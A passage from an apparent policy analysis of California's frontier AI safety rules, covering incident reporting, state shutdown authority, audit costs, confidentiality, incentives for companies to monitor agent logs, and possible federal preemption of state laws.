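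If the state stopped a popular chatbot, millions of users would notice within minutes, and officials would probably have to explain why. In that case the state could make the first public report. If it stopped a model that only the developer's staff used, outsiders wouldn't notice. Either way, officials could use this power only after someone had told them about the danger. The power may also make developers more reluctant to tell them, because a frank report could become the evidence for closing down their product.

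### Objections and replies

In 2025 California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). That is small compared with the revenue of the companies concerned, but much of it would come from the state's general fund. Newsom's advisers also propose adding a surcharge to auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. As long as audits are voluntary, a surcharge gives developers a reason to buy fewer. Arnold and Llerena, however, argue that most of the cost lies in producing the information, so a state that keeps the information in one office pays most of the cost without getting the benefit.

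Developers fear losing trade secrets, and officials worry about publishing instructions for an attacker. Clear confidentiality rules address much of this, and Anthropic's list of what evaluators should keep secret is short. The objection is stronger against giving unredacted findings to a state agency, because the agency would hold information about every major laboratory's weaknesses in one place, and foreign intelligence services would want to read it.

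A rule that covers unexpected behaviour could overwhelm Cal OES with trivial reports, since agents do unexpected things every day. Arnold and Llerena would let regulators remove a type of event from the reporting list once they understood it. Given the FDA's experience with surgical staplers, a regulator that stops asking for individual reports should at least keep publishing the number of events.

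Ziosi and the other contributors to the Carnegie study of November 2026 count how incident reports are sorted among the choices that will shape SB 53 for years. Better sorting wouldn't change who reports first, but it could determine whether anyone acts on the report. One of the contributors now works at Cal OES, which will do the sorting. Another, Tino Cuéllar, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He welcomed the attention Newsom's recommendations gave to independent evaluation.

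The most serious objection is that reporting rules give companies a reason not to look for incidents. Suppose one company reads all of its agents' logs and reports 20 incidents, while another with the same number of incidents reads 5% of its logs and reports one. The careless company looks safer. Arnold and Llerena suggest that governments could let companies combine and anonymise their reports, so that no company is penalised for finding incidents, but this would make it hard for officials to follow up. They also suggest setting a minimum standard for monitoring. If both companies had to read half their logs, each would expect to find about ten incidents. The monitoring rule that OpenAI asked for could set this minimum, and an outside evaluator could check that companies were reading the logs.

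### Will Washington replace the state laws?

None of the California recommendations is binding. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

Federal law could override state disclosure laws. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* sets out the likely arguments. The government could argue that making a company publish a safety framework is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts, or that one state's rules in effect govern a developer's business everywhere. The first argument mainly concerns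 the public documents. If it succeeded and the confidential reporting requirements survived, regulators would still receive reports, but the public would lose access to the frameworks.

But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress had not passed a replacement by mid-November 2026. Illinois enacted its law seven months after the order. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three similar state laws amount to a national standard in practice, since developers release the same models everywhere. Congress could also copy SB 53 into federal law and override the states' versions. First notices would then go to a federal office, but the reporting threshold would stay as high as it is now. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objected that such a law would also lack emergency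 powers. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has since won a seat in Congress, has pledged to introduce a federal safety bill.

For now the federal approach is voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which nobody can enforce in court. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The auditor would probably report to that committee, leaving the company to decide whether to tell anyone else.

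Earlier that month, Wiener and the legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws had asked the laboratories to make their own agreement on the pace of development and have outside parties verify it. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quoted them as saying that the agreement should not replace government action. If the outside verifiers could publish their findings, the public would have a source of first reports that the White House accord, as the Associated Press described it, does not clearly provide.
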